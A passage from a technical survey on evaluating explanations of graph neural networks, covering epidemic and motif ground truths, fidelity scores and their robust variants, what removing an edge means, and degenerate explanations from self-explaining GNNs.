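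In a simulated epidemic, several chains of transmission can explain the same infection. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* counts only the recorded chain as correct, although the network is never given that chain. If a person has two infected neighbours who are equally likely to pass on the disease, an explanation that credits both would be more accurate than the record.

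*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) handles this better. Its simulation has 500 people, five of them infected at the start, and 20 meetings in each time step. A meeting between an infected and a healthy person transmits the disease with probability 0.1 if both wear masks and 0.9 otherwise. The simulation runs 1,000 times, and every infection chain with a probability above 5% counts as correct. Each meeting has a time, so these chains also show when each step happened.

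However, this ground truth describes how the disease spreads, and the network may predict infections differently. Infection is partly random, so even predictions based on the exact probabilities would be only about 84% accurate. A network could come close to that accuracy by estimating how many infected people someone is likely to have met, without following separate chains of infection.

### Starting from the mechanism

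The alternative is to start with a network whose mechanism is known and derive the ground truth from it. The hand-set network with red and blue edges and the linear network for negative evidence are two examples. In both, the correct explanation follows from the weights.

DT+GNN gives a similar example for networks that learn from data. It was tested on Tree-Cycle, an early benchmark that attaches rings of six nodes to a binary tree. The usual ground truth for a node in a ring is the whole ring. DT+GNN learned a simpler rule, which recognises ring nodes by their neighbours' degrees. Nodes in a ring mostly have two edges, whereas nodes in the tree mostly have one or three. Applying the rule requires only the node's neighbours and their neighbours, so the node on the far side of the ring and the two edges leading to it are unnecessary.

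That proves that training can find this rule, which is enough to put the usual ground truth in doubt, although an ordinary GNN may not use it.

Networks with known mechanisms have to be small or unusual enough for a person to read, and an explainer that works on them may fail on a large trained network. In a linear network, GNN-LRP's walk scores also equal the terms of the output by definition, so a test on such a network would check the code more than the method. The disputed cases involve ReLUs, biases and attention, where knowing every weight still does not determine how to divide the output, because researchers disagree about what a correct division would be.

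A compromise is to control what a network is likely to learn. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) does this with the MixMotif dataset. In the clean version, each pattern appears equally often with each type of base graph, so the network has to use the pattern. In the biased version, certain patterns tend to appear with certain base graphs, so the network can use the base graph as a shortcut. The paper tunes each explainer on the network trained on clean data, then applies it with the same settings to the network trained on biased data. A good explainer should reveal that the second network relies on the base graph.

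The paper acknowledges that the exact ground truth for the biased network is unknown. The comparison requires only that the two networks differ in how much they rely on the base graph, which is a weaker assumption than most planted benchmarks need. Exchanging the base graphs and measuring how often each network's prediction changes tests this assumption.

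## Can removing edges and measuring the output replace a ground truth?

Without a known correct explanation, an evaluator can still change the graph and run the network again. If an explanation contains what the network used, removing it should change the output, and removing everything else should not. Fidelity scores measure these two effects without annotations, so an evaluator can compute them for any trained network and dataset.

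### Two fidelity scores

Let $S_i$ be the explanation for graph $G_i$, and let $f(G)_{y}$ be the probability that the network gives to class $y$ when it receives graph $G$. In the usual definitions, which *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) follows, the scores over $N$ graphs are

$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\big) \qquad \text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\big)$$

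Fid+ is the drop in probability when the explanation is removed, so a high value suggests that the explanation is necessary. Fid- is the drop when only the explanation remains, so a low value suggests that it is sufficient.

Suppose a network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being toxic. Removing the explanation lowers the probability to 0.30, and keeping only the explanation gives 0.85. Fid+ is then 0.60 and Fid- is 0.05, which are both good scores because Fid+ should be high and Fid- low. For a second explanation, removal gives 0.80 and keeping only the explanation gives 0.88, so Fid+ is 0.10 and Fid- is 0.02. This explanation is sufficient but hardly necessary, as would be the case if it contained one of two identical toxic groups.

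*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) combines the two into a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-. The score is 0.74 for the first explanation and 0.18 for the second, because a harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. The paper also distinguishes between measuring the effect of a removal against the true label and measuring it against the network's own prediction. Only the second measures faithfulness. Suppose the true class is 1, the network predicts 2, and removing the explanation changes the prediction to 3. Measured against the true label, nothing has changed, since the network was wrong both times, but measured against the network's own prediction, the removal had a full effect.

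A score can't be interpreted without its exact definition, because papers differ in several ways:

- **Swapped names.** *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* computes "Fidelity+" by adding the top features to an empty input and "Fidelity-" by removing them, so the signs have the opposite meaning.
- **Absolute values.** Some versions ignore the sign of the change. If removal lowers one probability by 0.30 and raises another by 0.30, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 0.30.
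- **Size.** The whole graph is a perfect explanation by Fid-, and usually does well on Fid+ too. Scores are comparable only between explanations of similar size.

### Graphs unlike any in the training data

A molecule in MUTAG has about 30 atoms on average, while an NO₂ group has two bonds. If the explanation is an NO₂ group, the evaluator computes Fid- by giving the network only those two bonds. The network was not trained on such graphs, so its output may be unreliable. A drop in probability could mean that the explanation left out something important, or only that the input was unlike the training data. Fid+ has the same problem, since removing the explanation's edges from a molecule also leaves an unusual graph.

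Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, tested how much these inputs differ from the original graphs. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, to reduce each BA2Motif graph to two numbers. The planted patterns alone and the graphs without them were both clearly separated from the original graphs. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found more direct evidence of a problem in a network trained on MUTAG. The network's internal vectors for the explanations of toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified these fragments as non-toxic.

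The problem can reverse the ranking of explainers. Amara and colleagues scored three artificial explainers whose quality they knew in advance: one that returned the ground truth, one that ranked edges at random, and one that inverted the ground truth, ranking the worst edges first. The inverted explainer had by far the best fidelity on a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, and the random one did on BA2Motif.

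The output change is still a fact about the network. If a network predicts yes only when a graph contains a ring and has at least 20 edges, then keeping only the ring changes the prediction to no, and Fid- measures this change correctly. The objection is that the evaluator wanted to know which edges produced the original prediction, and the network's behaviour on fragments can be unreliable evidence of that.

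### Retraining on the altered graphs

GInX-Eval makes the altered graphs familiar by training on them. For each explainer, the procedure is:

1. Rank the edges of every graph in the dataset by the explainer's scores.
2. Remove the top fraction $t$ of the edges from every training and test graph.
3. Fine-tune the network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy.
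5. Repeat for values of $t$ from 0.1 upwards, starting from the original graphs each time.

If accuracy stays low after fine-tuning, unfamiliarity is no longer a likely cause, so the missing edges probably carried information about the label. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\, 0.1,\, \ldots,\, 0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

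A rise of 0.2 in the first step adds 0.2 to the total, while the same rise in the last step adds only 0.04.

Amara and colleagues tested the procedure on BA-HouseGrid, where each graph contains either houses or grids and these patterns make up about 6.5% of the edges. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three artificial explainers, including the inverted one, which removes uninformative edges first. With fine-tuning, the explainers came out in the order that a valid test should produce. Accuracy fell sharply after the ground-truth explainer had removed 10% of the edges, began to fall after the random explainer had removed 20%, and did not fall for the inverted explainer.

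They then applied it to published explainers. The edges removed by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, PGExplainer and two others were less informative than randomly chosen ones. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did better than the gradient methods, whereas ordinary fidelity had ranked the gradient methods higher.

However, an explainer that does no better than random on this test may still be good, because on every dataset except one, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the ground truth. The networks were also not very sensitive to changes in the edges. Randomly changing half the edges in MUTAG lowered accuracy only from 91% to 85%.

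The more basic objection is that fine-tuning produces a different network. Suppose the original network detects NO₂ groups and ignores NH₂ groups, and that most toxic molecules in the data contain both. A faithful explanation marks the NO₂ group. Once that group is missing from every molecule, fine-tuning can teach the network to detect NH₂ instead. Accuracy then recovers, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score. GInX-Eval therefore measures whether a network can learn the label from the remaining edges. The original network may still have used the removed ones.

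When a network is retrained, the pattern of what was removed can also reveal the class. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem in *F-Fidelity*; earlier work had found it in image classifiers, with missing pixels. In a graph, an explainer might remove a bond next to a nitrogen atom only from toxic molecules. The retrained network can then learn that a missing bond next to nitrogen indicates toxicity, and it stays accurate even if the removed bonds were important. The selector that encoded digits in its choice of pixel exploited a similar weakness.

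In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) deliberately move further from the original network by using an explainer's output to train a new one. The training discourages the new network from responding to unmarked nodes. They then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as molecules in a different weight range. The score is the percentage improvement over a network trained without explanations, so a rise in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77 scores 10%.

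The true cause of a label should remain predictive when other properties change, so this test checks whether an explanation has found the cause in the data. If the original network relied on a shortcut, a faithful explanation would mark the shortcut and do badly.

### Removing only a few edges

Robust Fidelity leaves the network alone and makes the changes to the graph smaller. For Fid+, it removes each edge of the explanation with a small probability $\alpha_1$. For Fid-, it keeps the whole explanation and also keeps each of the other edges with a high probability $\alpha_2$. With $E_\alpha$ for a random sample that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, the scores for one graph are

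$$\text{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))_y\big] \qquad \text{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))_y\big]$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives back the ordinary scores. Zheng and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9 and averaged over 50 samples. (F-Fidelity writes its second rate as a share to remove instead of a share to keep, so 0.9 in one corresponds to 0.1 in the other.)

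The validation test takes planted patterns as correct and damages them by random amounts, leaving out some true edges and adding some false ones. A good score should get steadily worse as the damage increases. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the damage, which would ideally be −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid-.

| Network and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
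| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA2Motif | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA2Motif | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The robust scores are almost perfect in seven of the eight cases, while ordinary fidelity is unreliable. In the eighth case, a GIN on Tree-Grid, every score ranks the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task, but its test accuracy was 97%. Perhaps the GIN doesn't use the whole planted grid, in which case the scores might be right and the ground truth wrong. We can't tell from this experiment because it treats the planted pattern as the correct explanation.

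The same doubt applies to one of their examples from MUTAG, which compares the chemically correct explanation with a wrong one that differs by ten edits.

| Score | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ (higher is better) | 0.619 | 0.697 |
| Fid- (lower is better) | 0.627 | −0.030 |
| Robust Fid+ (higher is better) | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Robust Fid- (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.352 |

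Ordinary fidelity ranks the wrong explanation above the correct one on both counts, while the robust scores rank the correct one higher. But the network is slightly more confident when it is given only the "wrong" edges than when it is given the whole molecule. This may happen only because the input is unfamiliar, or the network, which is right on about 81% of test molecules, may actually use something in those edges.

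Small removals can also understate the importance of edges that can substitute for each other. In the path A–B–C with a cutoff of 5, where either edge is enough for a yes, an explanation that contains both edges has an ordinary Fid+ (counting changed answers) of 1. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, both edges are removed in only one sample in a hundred, so the robust Fid+ is 0.01. Partial removal therefore has much the same weakness as testing one edge at a time. Raising $\alpha_1$ would help, but would again produce unfamiliar graphs. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation had the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2.

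### Fine-tuning once, before the test

F-Fidelity combines the two repairs. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on inputs with random elements removed, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the input. It then tests this copy using partial removal, with the same limit on how much of the input is removed. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the explanation has 40 of an input's 100 elements, removing half of the explanation would take away 20 elements. F-Fidelity removes at most 10, which keeps the amount removed within the range used in fine-tuning.

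Because the random removals do not depend on any explainer, they can't leak information about an explainer's choices, and one fine-tuned copy of the model can be used to evaluate every explainer. GInX-Eval requires fine-tuning separately for each explainer at each level of removal.

In these experiments, Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text, but not on graphs. They added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation and checked whether each score ranked the six versions correctly. For one image classifier with Grad-CAM explanations, the correlation between noise level and score should have been −1 when the important pixels were removed. It was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.99 for retraining, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity, the only method with the right sign. In most other tests, the two partial-removal methods, Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity,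 were nearly perfect.

On text, ordinary fidelity did about as well as the others, because random masking hurt the text classifier much less than the image classifier. Masking a random 10% of the pixels lowered the image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 42%, while masking the same share of the text lowered the text classifier's from 82% to 80%. Evaluators can therefore start by removing random parts of the input and measuring accuracy. If it holds up, the unfamiliarity of the altered inputs is probably not a serious problem at that level of removal. A GNN could be checked the same way by removing random edges.

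F-Fidelity can also help when the right size for an explanation is unknown. Because it caps how many elements are removed, adding unimportant elements to an explanation means that fewer of the removed elements are important, which lowers Fid+. Zheng and colleagues prove that the score rises until the explanation includes the whole group of most important elements, and falls when less important elements are added after the cap applies. The proof assumes that the explainer ranks the elements correctly and that the elements within each group matter equally.

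The objection that the test concerns a different network still applies, but less strongly, because the copy learned to handle missing elements in general and was not trained on the explainer's choices. However, its agreement with the original network fell as $\beta$ increased. An evaluator should at least report how often the two networks agree on intact inputs, although matching predictions do not show that the networks compute them in the same way.

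### What "removing an edge" means

All these repairs deal with how much is removed and how well the network handles the removal, but not with what the removal does inside the network. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges with setting edge weights to zero and found that the choice matters. The three best explainers by fidelity were the same under both methods on only one of six datasets. In the type of GIN they used, a zero weight does not block the message, because the layer adds a transformed weight to the sender's vector and still passes that vector on.

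*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) studies the two cleaner options, structural deletion and message suppression. Suppose a node averages messages of 6, 3 and 3, which gives 4, and an evaluator removes the two messages of 3. Structural deletion leaves only one neighbour, so the remaining message has a weight of 1 and the average rises to 6. Under message suppression, the node still divides by three, so the remaining message has a weight of 1/3 and the average falls to 2. The evaluator would conclude from structural deletion that the two edges held the value down, but from message suppression that they held it up.

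Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions give the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node vectors:

- **Adding a zero message changes nothing.** A sum meets this condition. A mean does not, because the zero still counts in the divisor.
- **The weight on each message does not depend on which other edges exist.** A GIN meets this condition, but a GCN and a graph attention network do not.

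The proof goes layer by layer. Both interventions start with the same node vectors. If the vectors entering a layer are the same under both, the messages on the surviving edges are the same too. These messages keep their weights (second condition) and the suppressed messages add nothing (first condition), so the vectors leaving the layer are also the same. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two violations can cancel.

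For a network that sums weighted messages, the difference between the two interventions at node $v$ in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\, \psi_{uv}$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $U$ the removed ones, $c_{uv}$ the weight on a message and $\psi_{uv}$ the message before weighting. The sum covers only the edges that survive. In the GCN version of the path, where deleting A–B raises C's message to B from 0.82 to 1, the whole difference of 0.18 comes from an edge that nobody removed.

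### Explainers and evaluators can choose differently

An explainer must also change the network to compute its scores, which involves the same choice as the evaluation, though this choice often goes unstated. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether the two choices interact. They used integrated gradients with an adjustable gate on every edge to build two rankings for each graph. For the structural ranking, the gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention. For the suppression ranking, it acts afterwards, on the finished message.

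They then scored both rankings under both interventions. Each test removed the top 10% to 50% of the edges in steps and measured the area under the curve of output change, so a larger area means the ranking found edges with more effect. They ran these tests on nine graph-classification datasets with GINs, GCNs and GATv2 networks, a revised type of graph attention network. They used 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and network type, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers.

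The GINs served as a control. As the theory predicted, the two interventions never differed by more than about 0.00001 on the output score across nine datasets. For the other networks, 11 combinations had classifiers good enough to analyse, and the table shows five of them. The first column of numbers is the structural ranking's lead when edges are deleted, the second is the suppression ranking's lead when messages are suppressed, and the third is their sum.

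| Dataset and network | Lead under deletion | Lead under suppression | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA2Motif, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

A positive interaction means that the structural ranking does relatively better when the evaluator deletes edges than when it suppresses messages. The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations. In nine of these, the structural ranking did better under deletion and the suppression ranking did better under suppression. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, the suppression ranking did better under both. The exception was BA2Motif, where the average combines a positive interaction with two layers and a negative one with three or more.

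This is strong evidence that the evaluator's choice can decide which of two rankings looks better, because everything else about them was the same. It is less clear how common the effect is, because all three GATv2 combinations involve molecules and the datasets were not a random sample.

The results also depend on the choice of output measure and on whether the evaluator removes both directions of an edge together. The figures above use the network's raw score for the predicted class. If the evaluator uses that class's margin over the others instead, the interaction appears in nine combinations and each ranking wins under its own intervention in eight. Removing one direction of an edge can leave the other in place. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, each ranking won under its own intervention in all 11 combinations, and the value for BA2Motif changed from −0.26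 to 0.33.

The results for GNNExplainer were less consistent. PyTorch Geometric's version applies its mask to finished messages, and Di Mauro and colleagues compared it with a version that applies the mask to the structure. In only four of the 11 combinations did each version score better than the other under the intervention that matched it. They also scored the PyTorch Geometric rankings alone under both interventions, and the scores differed clearly in seven combinations. But GNNExplainer often gave quite different rankings when they restarted it on the same graph, and a separate trial with up to 1,600 optimisation steps did not fix this. This noise may hide an effect of how the mask was built.

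The right intervention depends on the question. Finding out how the prediction would change if two people were not connected requires structural deletion, while finding out what information passed along the connection requires message suppression. Both can also take the network outside the conditions it was trained on. Deletion can produce chemically impossible molecules, and suppression produces combinations of degrees and messages that never occur in training.

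### What the scores can establish about GraphMask

GraphMask uses a third intervention, replacing messages with a learned baseline. If that baseline is 3, replacing the last two messages to the node that averages 6, 3 and 3 leaves the average at 4.

| What happens to the two messages of 3 | New average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The edges are deleted | 6 | +2 |
| The messages are set to zero | 2 | −2 |
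| GraphMask replaces them with its baseline | 4 | 0 |

GraphMask would correctly identify the content of these two messages as superfluous. An evaluator who deleted the edges or zeroed the messages would find a large change in the output and mark the explanation as wrong. Even in a GIN, where deleting an edge and zeroing its message have the same effect, GraphMask's replacement differs because a non-zero baseline still adds to the sum. A poor Fid- under deletion or zeroing is therefore weak evidence against a GraphMask explanation, since GraphMask uses the baseline to avoid the effect that lowers the score.

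The fairer test is to replace the rejected messages with the baselines and compare the outputs, but training already optimises GraphMask to keep those outputs close. A good result on a new graph shows that the kept messages are sufficient for that prediction, given those baselines, but not that they are necessary. An evaluator could test necessity by replacing the kept messages and leaving the others intact, which GraphMask's objective does not cover.

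Standard fidelity scores are also computed from a single subgraph applied to every layer of the network. GraphMask may keep an edge in the first layer and drop it in the third, which no single subgraph can represent. An evaluator who merges the layers before computing fidelity is testing a different explanation from the one GraphMask produced.

### What the scores can establish about relevant walks

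Node flipping, the test that favoured GNN-LRP, is a fourth intervention. Removing a node takes away its features, all its edges and its share of the readout. In the path, deleting the edge A–B lowers the output from 15 to 9, while removing node A instead lowers it to 8, because A's own value of 1 is also lost. Good results in node flipping show that sums of walk scores help predict the network's output on parts of the graph, at least well enough to order the nodes.

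Node-flipping tests provide little evidence about single walks. A→B→C has a relevance of 1 and C→B→A has a relevance of 2, but both visit the same three nodes. Every set of nodes that contains one walk also contains the other, so node flipping would give the same result if the two scores were exchanged. It also can't detect the layer in which a step occurs, because A→A→B and A→B→B visit the same two nodes.

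Message suppression can separate such walks if the evaluator suppresses one direction of an edge in one layer. To check C→B→A, for example, the evaluator can suppress its two steps separately and then together:

1. Suppressing the message from C to B in the first layer lowers the output by 6.
2. Suppressing the message from B to A in the second layer lowers it by 3.
3. Suppressing both lowers it by 7.

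The two separate losses add up to 9, 2 more than the joint loss. Only the walk that uses both messages is counted twice, so its contribution is 2, the same as its GNN-LRP score. Structural deletion would match GNN-LRP less closely in a GCN, because it also changes the weights of the remaining edges.

The match is exact here because the path has no ReLUs. In a trained network, suppressing a message can switch neurons on or off, and the change in output then includes effects that GNN-LRP is not designed to measure. If the walk score disagrees with that change, it fails to predict the effect of suppressing the message, but it may still describe the original run correctly.

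## Can an explanation pass these tests and still misdescribe the model?

Researchers usually validate a fidelity score by damaging a planted pattern and checking that the score gets worse. This does not show whether the score would catch an explanation unrelated to the prediction. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested several scores on explanations from self-explaining networks that were known to be false.

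In a self-explaining network, an extractor reads the whole graph and picks a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier predicts the class from that subgraph alone. Training adjusts both parts together. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, questioned whether restricting the classifier to the subgraph is enough to make the explanation faithful. They measured the faithfulness of several such networks and found limitations in both the networks and the measures.

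### An explanation that only encodes the answer

In the main example, each graph contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The network has to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so they carry no information about the answer. Yet a network can answer perfectly and give only these two nodes as explanations:

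$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} \text{no} & \text{if } R \text{ is green} \\ \text{yes} & \text{if } R \text{ is violet} \end{cases}$$

Here $e$ is the extractor, $g$ the classifier and $R$ the explanation. For a graph with 28 blue and 20 red nodes, the extractor compares the two counts and passes on the violet node, and the classifier outputs yes. The explanation correctly shows that the classifier used only the violet node, but it omits the extractor's comparison. A user would wrongly conclude that violet nodes matter. Exchanging green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier gives an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

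Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. The L2X selector that encoded a digit in its choice of a single pixel worked the same way.

### Why training does not rule it out

Azzolin and colleagues call the green and violet nodes an anchor set, meaning a set of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. They prove that if a dataset has an anchor set, five published types of self-explaining network (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations taken only from that set. The proof assumes that the graph determines the label, that relevance scores take only their extreme values, and that an explanation contains at least one node.

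The loss of SMGNN shows how this happens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|V|}\sum_{u} p_u + \frac{\lambda_2}{|V|}\sum_{u} H(p_u)$$

The first term measures classification errors. The second penalises large explanations, with $p_u$ for the score of node $u$ and $|V|$ for the number of nodes. The third penalises undecided scores, since the entropy $H$ is zero when a score is exactly 0 or 1. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward scores of 0.5.)

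The example graph has 50 nodes. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.4, the value used in the experiments, an explanation with only the violet node has a size penalty of 0.4/50 = 0.008, while one with all 48 red and blue nodes has a penalty of 0.384. Both allow perfect classification and have no entropy penalty, so the violet node, which is the false explanation, has the lower loss. Only an empty explanation would have a smaller size penalty.

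GSAT has a different penalty but the same weakness. The penalty is zero for a node whose score stays at a default value $r$ and $\log(1/r)$ for a node whose score is 1, so an explanation that selects a single node again has the lowest penalty. CAL's loss does not depend on the size of the explanation in this construction. The true and false explanations can reach the same loss, so training does not favour the true one.

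A second theorem extends the result to patterns of several nodes that need not appear in every graph. If these patterns are no larger than the true explanation, using them instead does not increase the loss. Both theorems show that the loss permits false explanations, but not how often training finds them.

### How often the scores reject false explanations

Azzolin and colleagues next trained networks to give irrelevant explanations that the researchers had chosen. They used GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. The theorems do not cover DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes. This training lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and the explanations closely matched the chosen ones in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset.

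There were three datasets besides the red and blue graphs. For handwritten digits converted to graphs, the planted explanations were background patches. For molecules that may cause mutations, they were all the carbon or all the hydrogen atoms. For sentences with positive or negative sentiment, they were a comma or full stop.

To compare the scores, Azzolin and colleagues defined a rejection ratio. For scores that test sufficiency, it is

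$$\text{RejRatio} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\; \max_{G' \in I}\; \mathbf{1}\big[g(e(G)) \ne g(e(G'))\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of graphs with their explanations, and $I$ the set of altered graphs that a score allows. A score rejects an explanation if any of up to 50 alterations outside it changes the predicted class or leaves the prediction close to undecided. For scores that test necessity, the alterations affect the explanation itself, and a score rejects it if any of them leaves the prediction unchanged. Since all the planted explanations are false, the ideal ratio is 100%.

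The table gives the lowest and highest percentage across the three networks. Suf replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph from the same class. CF (counterfactual fidelity) perturbs the relevance scores. EST is the test that Azzolin and colleagues propose.

| Score | Red and blue nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
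| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fid- | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| CF | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The low figures for red and blue nodes have simple causes:

- **Fid-** keeps only the explanation. A graph with just the green node has no red and no blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the extractor selects the green node again and the answer is still no.
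- **Robust Fid-** removes edges, but the answer depends on the numbers of nodes.
- **Suf** uses graphs from the same class, so the colour that was in the majority stays in the majority.
- **Fid+** removes the explanation. Without its green node, the classifier has nothing it can recognise and gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

The green node therefore passes both Fid- and Fid+. It counts as sufficient and necessary by the standard scores, although it plays no part in the comparison of red and blue. Any necessity score has this problem, because the classifier does depend on the node that encodes the answer.

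### Testing everything between the explanation and the graph

The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) keeps the explanation and considers every subgraph that contains it:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. EST takes the largest change, whereas most scores average over many alterations, which can hide a few revealing ones. Trying every subgraph is impossible, so the implementation samples them, keeping each node outside the explanation with probability one half and then each remaining edge with the same probability.

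For the graph with 28 blue and 20 red nodes, about 16% of samples would have no more blue nodes than red ones, so 50 samples would almost certainly expose the violet node. With 60 blue and 20 red nodes, fewer than one sample in 200,000 would have no more blue nodes than red ones. This probably explains why EST rejects only about half of the false explanations in this dataset. Deleting only blue nodes would expose the violet node at once, so the weakness is in the random sampling, not the definition. Azzolin and colleagues raised the number of samples to 1,000 for one network, but the rejection ratio rose only to about 65%.

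EST has the highest rejection ratio in seven of the 12 combinations and is within five points of the best in the other five. A test could do well on this benchmark by rejecting everything, so Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to give explanations that contain enough evidence, such as all the blue nodes when blue is in the majority. EST rejected 1% to 7% of these, whereas Suf rejected 35% to 93%. Suf might, for example, combine the 28 blue nodes with the 40 red nodes of another graph, which reverses the answer. Suf's 99% rejection ratio on molecules is therefore less impressive, because Suf also rejects many explanations that do contain enough evidence.

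EST has three blind spots or sources of error:

- **Surplus nodes.** An explanation that adds irrelevant nodes to the relevant ones passes, and so does the whole graph.
- **Evidence against the answer.** Azzolin and colleagues prove that an exhaustive EST accepts every prime implicant. In the star task, it would therefore accept the three x edges without the y edges that the network also had to count.
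- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A prediction may change only because a sampled subgraph is unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms because they consider a missed false explanation worse.

False explanations can also look right. In another experiment, the digit images had coloured corners that revealed the class. The networks learned to highlight only the digit, so their explanations matched the expected ones almost perfectly. When Azzolin and colleagues gave the corners the colours of other classes, accuracy fell from about 100% to below 4%, which showed that the networks relied on the corners. Robust Fid- rejected none of one network's explanations and 16% of the other's. EST rejected 51% and 54%, little better than Fid-'s 51% and 45%.

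### False explanations that nobody planted

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the networks normally, with settings that favour small explanations. The table describes typical explanations from single training runs, while the percentages are averages over several runs.

| Network and data | Accuracy | What the explanations highlight | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, red and blue | 98.9 | Green and violet nodes for "no", nothing for "yes" | 86.8 | 54.1 |
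| DIR, red and blue | 98.0 | The violet node for "no", one blue node for "yes" | 70.2 | 27.7 |
| GSAT, red and blue | 100.0 | One red or one blue node | 59.3 | 12.0 |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8 | Background patches | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| DIR, sentences | 82.5 | Punctuation and common words | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7 | The digit and some background | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| SMGNN, sentences | 83.0 | Emotional words | 4.3 | 1.7 |
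| GSAT, sentences | 84.0 | The whole sentence | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between runs. In the SMGNN run described in the first row, Fid- rejected none of the explanations for "no", while EST rejected 99%. GSAT's explanation, a single red or blue node, resembles the single edge that erasure search kept in the star task. The node has the right colour, but the explanation omits nearly everything the network had to count.

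These results show that false explanations can arise without manipulation, but not how common they are. Azzolin and colleagues cut the share of nodes DIR could keep from 50% to 1% for the red and blue graphs, and from 60% to 10% for sentences. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that weak constraints on size instead leave redundant parts in the explanations, and that the explanations then differ between networks trained with different random seeds. EST cannot detect this redundancy.

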